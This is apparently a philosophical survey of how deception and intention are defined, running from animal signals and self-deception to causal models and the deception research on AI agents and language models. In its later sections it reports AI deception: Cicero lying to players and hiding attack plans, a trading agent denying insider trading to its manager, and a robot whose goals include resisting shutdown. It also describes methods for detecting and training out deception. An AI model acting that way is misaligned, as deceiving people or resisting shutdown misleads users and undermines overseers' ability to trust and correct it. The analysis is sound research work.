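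Artiga and Paternotte's main argument against a benefit condition comes from human lies. In an experiment by Erat and Gneezy, some participants told a lie that cost them a little and helped someone else a lot. Other people spread damaging rumours at a risk to their own reputations. Both groups are lying, so a general definition should not depend on who gains. Artiga and Paternotte found no real animals that deceive at their own expense, so they used hypothetical ones. In one example, a mutation makes some monkeys much better than the rest at detecting an elusive predator, and these monkeys warn the group with the alarm call for a different danger. The others escape, though not in the ideal way, while the caller risks drawing the predator's attention.

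Oddly, because the definition depends on history, if a sudden mutation made many animals misuse a signal, the misuse would not count as deception, however much the animals benefited. Artiga and Paternotte would call it a collective error, because the misuse would not yet exist *for* its misleading effect. But a person who invents a new lie deceives people the first time she tells it. Artiga and Paternotte say this is because her intention gives the lie its function. When Bill Clinton denied having sexual relations with "that woman", his statement had the function of causing a false belief because he intended it to. The definition therefore covers both lies and firefly signals, but it still needs intention to explain ordinary lies.

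### Deceiving chicks for their own good

Artiga and Paternotte's 2017 definition doesn't specify what counts as "misinformation", and Birch points out a problem with using Skyrms's definition of the term. Suppose a species of monkey has one alarm call for both leopards and eagles. When a leopard approaches, the call also raises the probability of an eagle, so by that definition it carries misinformation. The call also exists because of the alarm it causes in listeners. An honest warning would then count as deceptive merely because the monkeys have too few calls.

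Birch's own definition looks at why the *receiver* responds. A signal sent in the actual situation is deceptive if it meets four conditions:

- The signal makes the receiver behave in a certain way.
- The receiver does this not because it benefits receivers in the actual situation, but because it benefits them in some other situation, which the signal makes more probable.
- The sender sends the signal as part of a strategy, meaning a pattern of behaviour that can pass from one generation to the next.
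- Selection has maintained the strategy at least partly because of what the receiver's behaviour achieves in the actual situation.

The predatory firefly meets all four conditions. Males fly towards answering flashes because doing so has led them to mates, and the predator's flash makes a mate more probable. The result is the same in every row of the table above, because the definition does not depend on whether the flash also makes a predator more probable. The shared alarm call is not deceptive, because fleeing benefits the listeners whether the danger is a leopard or an eagle.

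None of the conditions requires the sender to gain or the receiver to lose, so animals could in principle tell something like white lies. Birch's example is a bird called the southern pied babbler. Adults give a "purr" call when they bring food, and nestlings learn to associate the call with food by the age of 14 days. Soon after the young leave the nest, adults also use the call without food, including in the minutes after an alarm. The fledglings come towards the adult because the call has meant food, and so move away from the predator. Adults probably keep using the call this way because it saves the fledglings' lives.

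This deception is altruistic in the biological sense only if the call reduces the adult's own chances of surviving and reproducing, and nobody has established whether it does. Birch had found no other convincing case of cooperative deception in animals.

### Copying an honest model

Artiga and Paternotte (2023), in *Deception as Mimicry*, answer Birch by replacing misinformation with false representation. On their account, a trait mimics a model if its function is to cause in the receiver the same representation that the model would cause, by being a partial copy of the model. Mimicry is deceptive if its function is to cause a false representation. This makes deception a kind of mimicry, whereas many biologists classify mimicry as a kind of deception.

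Monarch and viceroy butterflies look alike and both taste unpleasant, so a bird that has tried one avoids the other. The resemblance keeps the bird from telling them apart, but its function is not to make the bird represent anything falsely, so Artiga and Paternotte classify it as mimicry without deception. They no longer accept that hiding the truth is enough for deception. An alarm call that leaves open which predator is coming is not deceptive either.

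On this view, a liar copies what an honest speaker would say. He can do this with a sentence that nobody has spoken before, just as some caterpillars look like a snake without resembling any particular species. The car seller also fits this description. His remark is true, but it sounds like something a long-standing owner would say, and he uses it to make the buyer think he is one.

This account needs a theory of what the receiver represents. If the male firefly takes an answering flash to mean "mate or predator", his representation is true and the predator has not deceived him. Skyrms remarked that we could read her flash as "I am the kind who sends this signal", which would make it true. Artiga and Paternotte recognise that they have to exclude such readings, and think a theory based on function could do so. The puzzle about males who expect the mimicry therefore becomes a question about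 what a firefly's mental states represent, which is not obviously easier to answer.

### People who do not know that they deceive

Krstić argues that the same approach works for people. In *A Functional Analysis of Self-Deception* (2025), he defends the view that someone deceives another person if and only if the function of her behaviour is to mislead and it does mislead that person. She need not intend this. We can set out his argument in six steps:

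1. Deception is never a mere mistake or accident. Someone who believes that Sydney is the capital of Australia, and tells a friend so, misleads him by mistake and does not deceive him.
2. Requiring an intention to mislead is one way to exclude mistakes, but requiring a function also excludes them. We need the second way for animals, which deceive without such intentions.
3. Human behaviour can have the function of misleading even when the people concerned do not know it.
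4. These people resemble the *Photuris* female in the respect that matters. She flashes because food comes down when she does, and she has no idea that it comes because she has misled it.
5. If she deceives, then so do they.
6. Intentional deceivers also satisfy the definition. A swindler wants his victims' money and misleads them to get it, so misleading is the function of his lies.

His main example for the third step is belladonna. Some women in Renaissance Venice used an extract of this plant to dilate their pupils, because people thought large pupils beautiful. Modern studies have found that people's pupils dilate most when they look at someone they find sexually stimulating. Krstić concludes that the women looked more attractive because their eyes gave a false impression of sexual interest. They could not have intended to create this impression, since they did not know that sexual interest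 dilates the pupils.

Krstić distinguishes the function of a behaviour from its result. The function of the heart is to beat, and the result is that blood circulates. Similarly, the function of the belladonna was to mislead, and the result was that the women looked attractive, which was all they intended.

The third step is the most open to doubt. Venetian women presumably kept using belladonna because it made them look attractive. Misleading was its function only if they looked attractive because of the false impression it gave. The studies of pupils make this plausible, but they do not show why Venetians admired large eyes. If Venetians had simply come to like them, as people come to like a hairstyle, the practice did not depend on misleading anyone.

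Krstić also uses the example of a desperate job candidate who follows advice not to be himself at interviews. A critic could say that the candidate foresees the false impression and accepts it because he wants the job, so he has at least an indirect intention to mislead. Krstić replies that some candidates would not realise what they were doing. His argument depends on these candidates, because a definition based on knowledge would already cover the rest.

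### Deceiving oneself

If deception requires an intention to deceive, it is hard to see how anyone could deceive herself. She would have to believe that something is false, as the deceiver, and also that it is true, as the victim. She would also have to keep her plan secret from herself. Some philosophers respond by dividing the mind into parts that deceive each other. Others, including Alfred Mele, say that self-deceivers do not intend to deceive themselves, but that their desires distort how they treat evidence.

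In Mele's example, Sid is in love with his classmate Roz. She refuses to date him and reminds him that she has a boyfriend, and he decides that she is playing hard to get. Krstić objects that, on Mele's account, Sid has only misread the evidence. That would be a mistake, and mistakes are not deception. He proposes instead that a person deceives himself about something if:

- a desire, emotion or interest leads him to act in a certain way, or he does so as part of an unconscious strategy;
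- the function of acting in that way, in that context, is to mislead;
- because of this, he ends up misled.

"Acting" here includes mental acts such as explaining evidence away. Sid's desire leads him to explain away Roz's refusals, and Krstić holds that such explanations have the function of misleading. Sid needs no plan to deceive himself, so he has nothing to hide from himself. He doesn't have to benefit either. Krstić gives the example of parents who wrongly convince themselves that they are to blame for their child's death from leukaemia. David Livingstone Smith's earlier functional theory excludes these parents because it requires self-deception to bring some benefit that explains it.

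However, under Krstić's definition, whether Sid deceived himself depends on facts that we may be unable to discover. Mele has suggested that people demand more evidence for a conclusion when believing it wrongly would harm them more. Krstić says that this mechanism does not have the function of misleading, so if it produced Sid's belief, Sid was only mistaken. Sid might have had the same thoughts either way. Krstić considers it fairly uncontroversial that rationalisations exist to mislead, but he is less sure about a man who ignores signs that his wife does not love him, because the man may just be avoiding something painful. Krstić reasonably treats finding the function of such behaviour as a separate task from defining self-deception, but until someone finds that function, we cannot say which of these men deceives himself.

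### The guide and the teacher

The guide who mistakenly sends a traveller the wrong way does not deceive him on any of these functional accounts. People give directions because directions usually help travellers, and her error does not help explain why she gives them. She does not deceive him under definitions based on intention or knowledge either.

Now suppose that guides in her town have sent travellers to the left for generations, because that road passes the shops and shopkeepers reward guides who bring them customers. New guides learn the directions from older ones and never hear the reason. Our guide is still sure that the station is to the left and says the same words as before, but on Krstić's definition she now deceives the traveller, because guides have kept giving these directions as a result of their misleading people.

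The teacher leaves out parasitic plants because a simple lesson is easier to follow. One pupil wrongly concludes that every plant feeds on sunlight, but his mistake does not help her teach, so under the functional definition it is a by-product and she does not deceive him. The traditional definition gives the same result, but the 2021 logic classifies her as a deceiver because she knows what the pupil will conclude.

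This verdict also depends on facts the teacher may not know. Simplified lessons may have spread because pupils remember a rule better when they think it has no exceptions. Their false belief would then be part of why such lessons succeed, and misleading pupils could be one of the functions of teaching this way. It would be odd if the teacher had to know why these lessons spread to tell whether she had been honest.

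### Function and responsibility

A philosopher who thinks that deception requires intention can accept everything biologists say about how misleading behaviour spreads. She can still reply that function explains why some people keep misleading others, but not what wrong they have done or whether they are responsible for it. The guide who learned the shopkeepers' directions is no more to blame than the guide who was simply wrong, so calling her a deceiver misclassifies her when we are assigning blame. Any blame belongs to whoever started the practice or knowingly profits from it.

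Krstić accepts part of this. He calls people *deceptive* if their behaviour has the function of misleading and *deceitful* if they also intend to mislead, and he thinks the women of Venice were blameless. But he denies that an innocent intention always excuses someone, pointing out that we feel tricked when we discover a person only pretended to like our cooking. This example gives him little support, because someone who praises a meal she dislikes usually knows she is creating a false impression, and her knowledge explains our complaint at least as well as the function of her praise does.

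The function of a behaviour can still affect what a person ought to do once she learns about it. If a traveller returns and tells the second guide where the station really is, and why the town's guides have always said otherwise, the guide can no longer give the old directions in good faith. She also has a reason to warn the other guides, which she would not have had if the mistake had been hers alone.

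## Intention defined by what an agent would otherwise have done

The function of people's behaviour is a poor guide to what they were trying to do, because they may not know that function. Logics with an intention operator do not reveal intent either, because the modeller has to stipulate what each agent intends. The counterfactual test of Ward and colleagues, which separated Bob's insurance money from the loss of Alice's car, is based instead on what the agent would have done if the result had been certain whatever it did.

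Working out what someone would have done requires a *causal model*, which consists of variables and equations. Suppose a seller tells a customer that a poor product is excellent. One variable records whether he praises the product, another whether she believes it is excellent, a third whether she buys it, and a fourth how much he gains. Each equation gives the value of one variable in terms of those that directly affect it. A diagram shows these connections as arrows, here praise → belief → sale → gain. Anything that comes from outside the model, such as the customer's mood, is part of the *setting*. An *intervention* sets a variable to a chosen value regardless of its usual causes and leaves the other equations unchanged. For example, if we intervene to make the customer believe the product is excellent, the model shows that she will buy it even if the seller says nothing.

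### The guarantee test

Kleiman-Weiner, Gerstenberg and colleagues (2015), in *Inference of intention and permissibility in moral decision making*, used comparisons of this kind to explain people's judgements about trolley problems, in which someone can divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, then gave a definition for causal models. It tells us whether an agent intended to affect certain variables:

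1. Calculate her expected utility from the action she took. This is the average value to her of the possible results, weighted by how likely she thinks they are.
2. Calculate her expected utility from an alternative action, but hold the variables at the values that her actual action would have given them. The alternatives come from a *reference set*, which the modeller chooses.
3. She intended to affect the variables if some alternative is now at least as good as what she did, and if holding only some of them would not have been enough.

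The last step allows for people who act for several reasons. Suppose Louis plants a bomb at a table where Rufus and Sibella will have lunch, and each death is worth 50 units to him. If Rufus were certain to die anyway, Louis would still plant the bomb to kill Sibella, and vice versa. He would stop having a reason to plant it only if both were certain to die anyway, so he intended both deaths. If he wanted only Rufus dead, he would have no reason to plant it once Rufus was certain to die, and Sibella's death would be a side effect.

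Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner take the intended *outcome* to be the best one the agent considers possible. Ward and colleagues object with the example of an algorithm that recommends videos and gains when the user watches them. Sometimes the user falls asleep with the app running, which is the best outcome for the algorithm. Under the 2018 definition, the algorithm intends only this outcome, which it cannot influence, and not the ordinary watching for which it chose the videos.

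Ward and colleagues therefore fix outcomes only in particular settings. Their main condition is:

E_π[U] ≤ E_π̂[U, with Y held at its π-values in the settings W]

Here π is the agent's policy (its rule for choosing actions), π̂ is an alternative policy from the reference set, U is the agent's total utility, and Y is a set of variables. The agent intentionally causes an outcome if the outcome's variable is in Y, the actual setting is in W, the inequality holds, and neither Y nor W could be smaller. W excludes settings in which the user falls asleep, because fixing an outcome that would have happened anyway makes no difference. The model represents the agent's causal beliefs, which may be wrong.

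### Applying the test

The following numbers are invented. A sale is worth 10 to the seller, and he loses 1 by praising the product. The teacher values her class's understanding at 10 if she leaves out parasitic plants and at 6 if she includes them, and she loses 1 from one pupil's mistake. The barrister values convincing the juror at 10, loses 1 by giving her speech, and thinks it has an even chance of working.

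| Result we are testing | Value of what the speaker did | Value of the alternative | Value of the alternative if the result were certain | Intended? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer believes the product is excellent | 9 | 0 (silence) | 10 | Yes |
| Pupil thinks every plant feeds on sunlight | 9 | 6 (longer lesson) | 5 | No |
| Class understands how plants feed | 9 | 6 (longer lesson) | 10 | Yes |
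| Speech convinces the juror | 4 | 0 (silence) | 5 | Yes |

If the customer were certain to believe that the product is excellent, the seller wouldn't say so. The test therefore counts the belief as intended, even though it is only a means to the sale. If the pupil were certain to make his mistake, the teacher would still give the short lesson, so she foresaw the mistake but didn't intend it. In the last row, we fix the juror's belief only in the half of cases where the speech would have worked.

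The 2021 logic of persuasion, which relies on knowledge, excludes the barrister and counts the teacher as deceiving her pupil. The guarantee test gives better results in both cases. Unlike Sobel's definition of a bluff, it also works when speakers lose nothing by talking. If the seller lost nothing by praising, staying silent would be exactly as good for the seller as praising, provided the belief was guaranteed, and the test requires only that.

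The nurse and the rival differ in the same way. If the patient were certain to suffer anyway, the rival would have no reason to give him the diagnosis, but the nurse would still want him to start treatment.

### Causes and instrumental goals

Ward and colleagues prove that if an agent intentionally causes an outcome, its decision is an *actual cause* of that outcome in the agent's own model. In particular, the outcome would not have happened if the agent had chosen the alternative. If the alternative would have led to the same outcome in some setting, fixing the outcome there would change nothing. That setting could then be removed from W, but the definition requires W to be minimal.

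It follows that nobody can intentionally cause something they believe is beyond their influence. For example, when Bill tells a bald-faced lie by denying that he saw a murder, he knows that the investigator will not believe him whatever he says. He therefore cannot intentionally cause her to believe him.

Another theorem is that an agent can intentionally cause an outcome only if the diagram has a path of arrows from the agent's decision through the outcome to its utility. Conversely, for any diagram with such a path, some choice of equations and probabilities makes the outcome intended. But the path alone does not make the outcome intended. The teacher dislikes her pupil's mistake, so a path runs from her lesson through the mistake to her utility, but she does not intend the mistake.

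Everitt and colleagues had already used the same kind of path to identify *instrumental control incentives*, which are things an agent could benefit from controlling in pursuit of its goal. Ward and colleagues give the example of a coffee-fetching robot that has to get beans, work the espresso machine and resist anyone who tries to switch it off before it finishes. If any of these steps were certain to happen without its help, the robot could skip that step, so it intends all of them. For the same reason, it would intend for someone to hold a false belief if it needed them to hold that belief to get the coffee.

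### Inferring intentions from behaviour

We often do not know an artificial agent's utility or beliefs, but we may be able to change its environment. Ward and colleagues therefore also define *behavioural* intention. An agent behaviourally intends an outcome if it changes its policy when we guarantee that outcome, again fixing no more outcomes or settings than necessary. They prove that this definition agrees with the utility-based one if the agent always chooses the best policy, however we change its environment, and prefers one policy to another only when it is strictly better.

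Without those conditions, the behavioural definition covers many systems. A thermostat turns off the heating once the room is warm, so it would count as intending the room to be warm. Ward and colleagues accept that their definition is broad, and consider it more appropriate for systems that more closely resemble utility-maximising agents.

They apply it to earlier experiments with CoinRun, a video game in which the player has to collect a coin. One agent was trained on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers later put the coin directly in front of it, the agent still carried on to the end of the level, so it had not been going there to get the coin. Another agent, trained with coins in many places, no longer went to the end when the coin was in front of it, so it did intend to get the coin.

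Ward and colleagues also tested GPT-4, a language model from 2023. They told it to make a user say "banana", and it hinted at a long yellow fruit. It stopped hinting if the user had already mentioned a banana, but not if the user had mentioned an apple. In a third test, GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused when the user added that he already knew how to make it. Read the same way as the banana test, this would mean that GPT-4 had intended to teach him. Ward and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may not have recognised what the instructions were for until he mentioned C-4, or that the mention made it give more weight to avoiding harm. In either case, the extra sentence did more than guarantee an outcome, which is a risk whenever we intervene by telling a system something.

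Cano Córdoba, Judson and colleagues (2023), in *Analyzing Intentional Behavior in Autonomous Agents under Uncertainty*, look for evidence of intention without asking what the agent would do if the event were guaranteed. They measure how close its policy comes to making the event as likely as possible:

ρ = (P_agent − P_min) / (P_max − P_min)

P_agent is the probability of the event under the agent's policy, and P_max and P_min are the highest and lowest probabilities under any policy in the comparison. The difference between P_max and P_min measures the agent's influence. In one example, a simulated car hits a pedestrian on a slippery road where a parked truck blocks the view. The car scored 0.73, but its influence was only 0.18, which was too low to reach a verdict.

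They therefore varied the road surface, the visibility and the pedestrian's caution. They treated scores of 0.75 or higher as evidence of intention and scores of 0.25 or lower as evidence against it, but only if the average influence was at least 0.5.

| Driving policy | Scenarios examined | Score (ρ) | Influence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 21 | 0.86 | 0.52 | Evidence of intention |
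| Second | 100 | 0.53 | 0.64 | Not enough evidence |
| Third | 26 | 0.14 | 0.50 | Evidence against intention |

*Towards Responsible AI* (2025) describes the same procedure, including the rule for withholding a verdict.

This method does not need the agent's utility, but it cannot separate goals from side effects. Bob's fire makes both the insurance payment and the destruction of Alice's car as likely as possible, so both get the highest score. So does the pupil's mistake. The method also ignores the agent's beliefs, so the man who unknowingly infects a stranger on a train could score as highly as a poisoner. Cano Córdoba and colleagues acknowledge that they do not know the agent's beliefs, which is partly why they claim to find only incomplete evidence of intention.

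### A definition of deception with three conditions

Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023), in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, use the guarantee test to define deception. An agent S deceives an agent T about φ if:

- S intentionally causes T's decision;
- T has a false belief about φ;
- S does not believe φ.

They define belief by behaviour. An agent believes φ if it acts as though it had observed that φ is true, and would have acted differently if it had observed that φ is false.

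In one of their games, a signaller is strong with probability 0.9 and weak otherwise. It chooses to defend or retreat. A target sees this choice but not the signaller's strength, and wants to attack only if the signaller is weak. The signaller gains 2 if the target does not attack, and another 1 if it defends when strong or retreats when weak. In equilibrium, the signaller always defends, and the target attacks only if the signaller retreats.

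1. Always defending gives the signaller 3 when it is strong and 2 when it is weak, an average of 2.9.
2. The honest policy is to retreat when weak. The target then attacks, so the signaller gets only 1 in that case, and its average is 2.8.
3. If the target were certain not to attack, the honest policy would give 3 in both cases, which is better than 2.9. The signaller therefore intends the target not to attack.

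When the signaller is weak, the target acts as though the signaller were strong, but would have attacked if it had seen the weakness. The signaller does not believe it is strong, so it deceives the target.

The definition also gives plausible results in several of the test cases. It does not require S to say anything false, so it covers a car seller who needs the buyer to think he has owned the car for years. It does not cover the guide, who would have pointed the other way if she had seen the station there, or the nurse and the rival, who produce no false belief about the diagnosis.

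The teacher is harder to classify, because the first condition concerns the hearer's decision, not his false belief. Suppose she asks her pupil to write down how plants feed, wanting an answer that mentions sunlight, and he writes "All plants feed on sunlight". He would have written "most plants" if he had known about the exceptions, so he has a false belief. The longer lesson would have confused him, but it would have served her just as well as the short one if his answer had been certain anyway. She therefore intentionally caused his answer. She doesn't believe what he wrote, so all three conditions hold and she counts as deceiving him, even though his mistake was only a side effect by the guarantee test.

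We could avoid this result by requiring S to intentionally cause the *belief*. The model would then need a separate variable for T's belief, whereas Sahbane and colleagues infer that belief from T's decisions. We should not require S to intend the belief to be *false*, because most liars do not. The seller, for example, would be just as happy if his product were excellent.

The condition about decisions also excludes some clear cases of deception. Suppose a man tells his dying grandmother that he has got married, to make her happy. He is not trying to influence any of her decisions, so he does not deceive her under this definition. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (Starace, Baumgaertner and Soule, 2026) adapts the definition to algorithms and widens the condition to include intentional influence on the target's "acceptance of information". This would cover the grandson, but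 the teacher still counts as a deceiver because influencing her pupil's action is enough.

Defining belief by behaviour causes a different problem, because it can count a sincere but mistaken speaker as a deceiver. The politician who tells farmers that farming is the backbone of the country believes it, but he would have said it even if he didn't. If this remark is his only decision in the model, he therefore does not count as believing it. He then counts as deceiving the farmers if the remark is false, he makes it to win their votes, and they vote for him because they believe it.

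Sahbane and colleagues used their definition to train agents not to deceive. One method removes the link between S's action and T's decision during training, so S gains nothing from influencing T. With this method, the signaller in the game above learned to be honest. In another game, S sees a number and sends a signal, and T bets on the number. S usually gains when T is right, but one time in ten it would gain more from a particular wrong bet. With the link removed, S learned nothing, because its only way to gain was to influence T. A second method, *shielding*, checks each new policy against the definition and rejects deceptive ones, and with it S learned to report the number truthfully. Truthful reports also influence people's decisions, so a ban on all such influence is too broad.

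### Choosing the alternatives

The result of the guarantee test depends on the reference set. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner describe a man who takes a job that pays $1,000 and impresses his girlfriend. He could have taken another job with the same pay that would have pleased his parents. If the reference set contains only the option of having no job, he intends both to earn the money and to impress her. If it contains only the other job, he intends only to impress her, because he would have earned the money either way.

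This matters for the two car sellers whom a payoff function could not distinguish. The buyer held a true belief and a false belief about how long the seller had owned the car, and either was enough for a sale. One seller was counting on the true belief, and the other on the false one.

If we compare the remark with silence, both sellers intend the false belief, since silence would have worked as well if the buyer had held that belief anyway. If we compare it with adding "but I've only had it for a week", neither intends the false belief, because the full truth would also have sold the car. So the guarantee test cannot distinguish these sellers either. The full truth seems the better comparison for judging deception, since the buyer would have wanted to hear it, and Sahbane and colleagues likewise compare against an honest policy. But under that comparison, a seller who was counting on the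 buyer's mistake is judged not to have intended it.

Whether an agent counts as intending an outcome also depends on the model's variables. In one trolley problem, the side track loops back to the main track, and the trolley stops because it hits a man on the side track. If the model has separate variables for hitting him and for his death, an agent who pulls the lever intends to hit him but not to kill him. If one variable covers both, she intends his death. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner think the simpler model is appropriate if she cannot imagine hitting him without killing him.

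We also need to know what the agent wants, because only that separates the nurse from the rival. The behavioural definition uses experiments instead. We can rerun a program with the outcome guaranteed, but we can rarely do this with a person who has already spoken.

### The designer's intention and the system's

For an artificial system, we could also ask what its designers intended. Starace and colleagues do this, writing that an outcome is intentional if causing it is the reason for the algorithm's architecture. This can give a different answer from a test of the system's own behaviour.

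One of their examples is Cicero, which Meta built to play the negotiation game Diplomacy. Its designers trained its dialogue on truthful messages and wanted it to be largely honest. However, a filter discarded messages that would have revealed a hostile plan, so Cicero could talk about cooperation while preparing to attack. Starace and colleagues classify it as deceptive because of what it led other players to accept, although they agree that deception was not the design goal. That classification is hard to reconcile with assessing intent at the level of design. The designers presumably intended the filter to conceal Cicero's plans, since they would not have needed it if the other players could never discover them. But they could have intended this without intending to make anyone believe that Cicero had no such plans.

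Starace and Soule built a game character that works out what a player wants and then misleads them. One stage of the program reverses the player's profile, and the next writes advice to suit the reversed profile. In tests on simulated players, 95.8 per cent of the successful deception used misdirection rather than made-up facts. The stage that writes the advice treats the reversed profile as correct, so by itself it resembles a guide who gives wrong directions in good faith, even though the designers intended the whole system to mislead.

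Starace and colleagues argue that uncertainty and wilful ignorance cause less trouble for algorithms than for people, because the developer decides what the algorithm treats as true. The argument fits the game character, whose profiles the designers reversed on purpose, but it is less convincing for systems that learn their own policies. The designers of the first CoinRun agent wanted it to collect coins, but it learned to run to the end of the level. Designers' intentions are relevant to whether they are to blame for what a system does, but predicting what it will do requires evidence about the system itself.

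## Honesty and manipulation in language models

A language model is a program that produces text one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. Developers first train it to predict the next token in a huge collection of human writing, then train it further to give answers that people rate highly. Nobody specifies what it should believe or aim for, so a modeller using a belief or intention operator has to guess what the model believes or intends. The guarantee test is also unreliable when the only way to guarantee an outcome is to tell the model about it. Some researchers therefore define deception by its effects, while others ask what made the model choose its words.

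### Definitions based on effects

Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023), in *AI Deception*, define deception as systematically causing false beliefs in pursuit of some outcome other than the truth. They chose this definition because it does not require AI systems to have beliefs or goals. The word "systematically" excludes accidents, such as a guide's mistaken directions. The outcome takes the place of an intention, and might be winning a game, pleasing a user or imitating human writing. In one of their examples, Cicero, a program that plays Diplomacy, went offline for ten minutes during a game. When a human player asked where it had been, it replied that it was on the phone with its girlfriend.

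Park and colleagues also describe the false beliefs as a *means* to an outcome other than the truth, which narrows the definition. Some language models used to tell people that cracking their knuckles could cause arthritis, because many people had written this. The models were imitating human writing, and their readers' false beliefs did not help them imitate it. If deception requires false beliefs to be a means, this was not deception, although Park and colleagues include it among their examples.

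Chen, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *AI Deception: Risks, Dynamics, and Controls*, give a more formal definition based on the study of animal signals. At time t, a *signaler* sends a signal Y_t. The *receiver* forms a belief X_t and then takes an action A_t. The signal is deceptive if:

- A_t benefits the signaler, or could do so;
- A_t is a rational response for someone who believes X_t;
- X_t differs from what the signaler believes.

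In a longer exchange, deception is *sustained* if the receiver's beliefs keep diverging from the truth in a way that benefits the signaler.

All three conditions hold in the following example. A shopping assistant reads a product page that warns against wearing some boots in the rain, then tells a customer that the boots are waterproof. The customer believes the assistant and buys them, and the sale adds to the score that the developers trained the assistant to increase.

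Chen and colleagues point out that their definition does not attribute intention to the model. But it does attribute belief, because it compares the receiver's beliefs with the signaler's. This comparison is useful because it excludes an assistant that repeats a mistake from the product page in good faith.

The formula does not require the benefit to come from the false belief. Suppose the boots are waterproof and the customer buys them for that reason, but the description also leads him to believe falsely that they come from Italy. If X_t includes everything he now believes about the boots, the description is deceptive under the formula.

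Chen and colleagues are stricter when they distinguish deception from *hallucination*, in which a model makes something up, such as a book that does not exist. They treat a false statement as deception if the model makes it more often when it is more useful to the model, makes it repeatedly in similar situations, and benefits from its effect on the receiver. The link to usefulness brings their account closer to intention. If the assistant praises bad boots only when this will raise its score, we have some reason to think it does so for the sake of the score. Jones and Bergen (2024), in *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics*, call deception *strategic* when it depends on rewards or instructions in this way. They also count hallucinations as deception, but not as strategic.

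### Why the model chose its words

Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, argues that an output can look deceptive even though deception played no part in producing it. He imagines a trading system that tosses one coin to decide whether to trade on inside information and another to decide whether to admit it. A quarter of the time it trades and then denies it, but without any aim of misleading anyone. Shkolnikov reserves the word *deceit* for when a system misrepresents what it knows, intending to mislead someone and to achieve an objective.

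A language model could resemble the coins because it produces an answer in two stages. It first converts the text so far into an internal state, which gives every possible next token a score. A separate rule then selects a token, either by always picking the highest score or by picking at random in a way that favours high scores. Shkolnikov describes four mistakes researchers can make about this process and tests for them in the models Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B.

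*Deferred commitment* is the mistake of treating a later report as evidence of an earlier choice. Shkolnikov told the models to choose one of ten options secretly and answer only "DONE". Every run had the same text up to that point, and therefore the same internal state, so no run could contain its own secret choice. When he then asked which option the model had chosen, the answers ranged over all ten. When the instructions had named the secret option, the models gave it a probability of about 99.9 per cent. A model that names one number early in a guessing game and a different one later may therefore not be lying about its choice, because it may never have made one.

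*Selection misattribution* is the mistake of assuming that a model gave its highest score to the answer it produced. Shkolnikov showed Gemma and Qwen a log of equipment faults and asked yes-or-no questions about it. The random selection rule could produce a false answer in 123 of 480 cases for Gemma and 31 of 480 for Qwen. In those cases, about one answer in five was false, and sometimes the model had scored the true answer higher. The distinction between scoring and selection matters for explaining an answer, but it is a poor excuse for a company selling the model, because the company also chooses the selection rule.

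*Utility misattribution* is the mistake of assuming that a model favoured a false answer because it would mislead someone. To test this, Shkolnikov adapted an experiment by Scheurer and colleagues. The model plays Alpha, a trading system that has traded on a secret tip about a merger. Alpha must say whether it had non-public information, and a manager called Amy will read its answer. In one version Amy knows nothing about the tip, and in the other she already knows, so a denial cannot mislead her. Gemma's preference for denying the tip was 33 percentage points higher when Amy did not know, and Qwen's was 13 points higher. The difference depended heavily on how the question was phrased. With positive phrasing it was 59 points for Gemma and 25 for Qwen, but with negative phrasing it was only 8 points for Gemma and 1 for Qwen.

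This experiment complements the guarantee test by making the false belief impossible instead of certain. But the sentence about Amy's knowledge also stated the correct answer to the question, that Alpha had heard about the merger before it was public. Repeating the answer could explain the result by making the models more likely to give it, whatever Amy knew. A control version could repeat the fact without mentioning her. Shkolnikov ran a follow-up experiment on how he worded Amy's beliefs, but it was inconclusive.

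Shkolnikov also told the models that Alpha's objective was to maximise returns. This made them more likely to deny the tip, even when a denial would forfeit the profits, so they had apparently not just adopted the objective and worked out how to achieve it. He treats this result as exploratory because the models did not reliably recognise what a denial would cost.

*Emergence misattribution* is the mistake of assuming that a model devised a deceptive strategy itself. Shkolnikov gave the models an objective and a reason to hide the tip, and in some runs he also told them how to hide it. Describing the tactic raised the preference for concealment by about 48 points in Gemma and 24 in Qwen. Even when the instructions don't describe a tactic, the model may have learned one from human writing.

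A strategy's origin does not determine whether someone using it is deceptive. A new salesman who learns a misleading pitch from his manager, and uses it because it misleads customers, deceives them as much as the manager does. Shkolnikov's definition of deceit likewise allows the objective to come from outside the system. The origin does matter to whether the model has *agency*, meaning behaviour driven by an objective of its own. He knows of no experiment on deceptive behaviour that has established that a model has agency.

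### Beliefs that change with the prompt

All these accounts except Park and colleagues' depend in some way on what the model believes or knows. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, explain why a model's beliefs are hard to establish. They hold that an agent has a belief to the extent that attributing it helps us predict what the agent does. If we know what someone wants and see how they act, we can often infer what they believe. This works fairly well for animals, because we can usually assume that they want things like food and safety. With a language model, we are often unsure about both its beliefs and its aims.

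We can also detect insincerity in people when their actions contradict their words. A man who calls a bridge safe but refuses to cross it probably doesn't think it is safe. A model that only holds conversations may contradict itself, but then we have two statements and no action to help us choose between them.

Models also play roles. In one test, the instructions cast the model as a secret service agent guarding classified documents and suggest how it could explain away an incident. When the President asks whether the documents are secure, Gemini 2.5 Pro assures him that they are, but it also describes its own rigid posture and steady voice, as if writing a novel. In BIC, a lie requires the speaker to intend the hearer to believe something. The President is fictional, and the model may assume that the person who wrote the scene knows this, so it may not intend anyone to believe its answer.

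Park and colleagues reply that models can learn to adopt deceptive roles, and that this can cause harm whether or not we call it role play. They are right about cases where someone outside the fiction relies on what the model says. For example, a model playing a trustworthy financial adviser can cost a real customer his savings.

A prompt may change what the model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a rival company's model, and then found it very difficult to make Gemini drop this claim. They could easily end its other roles, such as the secret service agent, by telling it to stop role-playing. They suggest that the prompt had changed Gemini's belief about its identity. If so, Gemini, like the guide, was sincere but mistaken.

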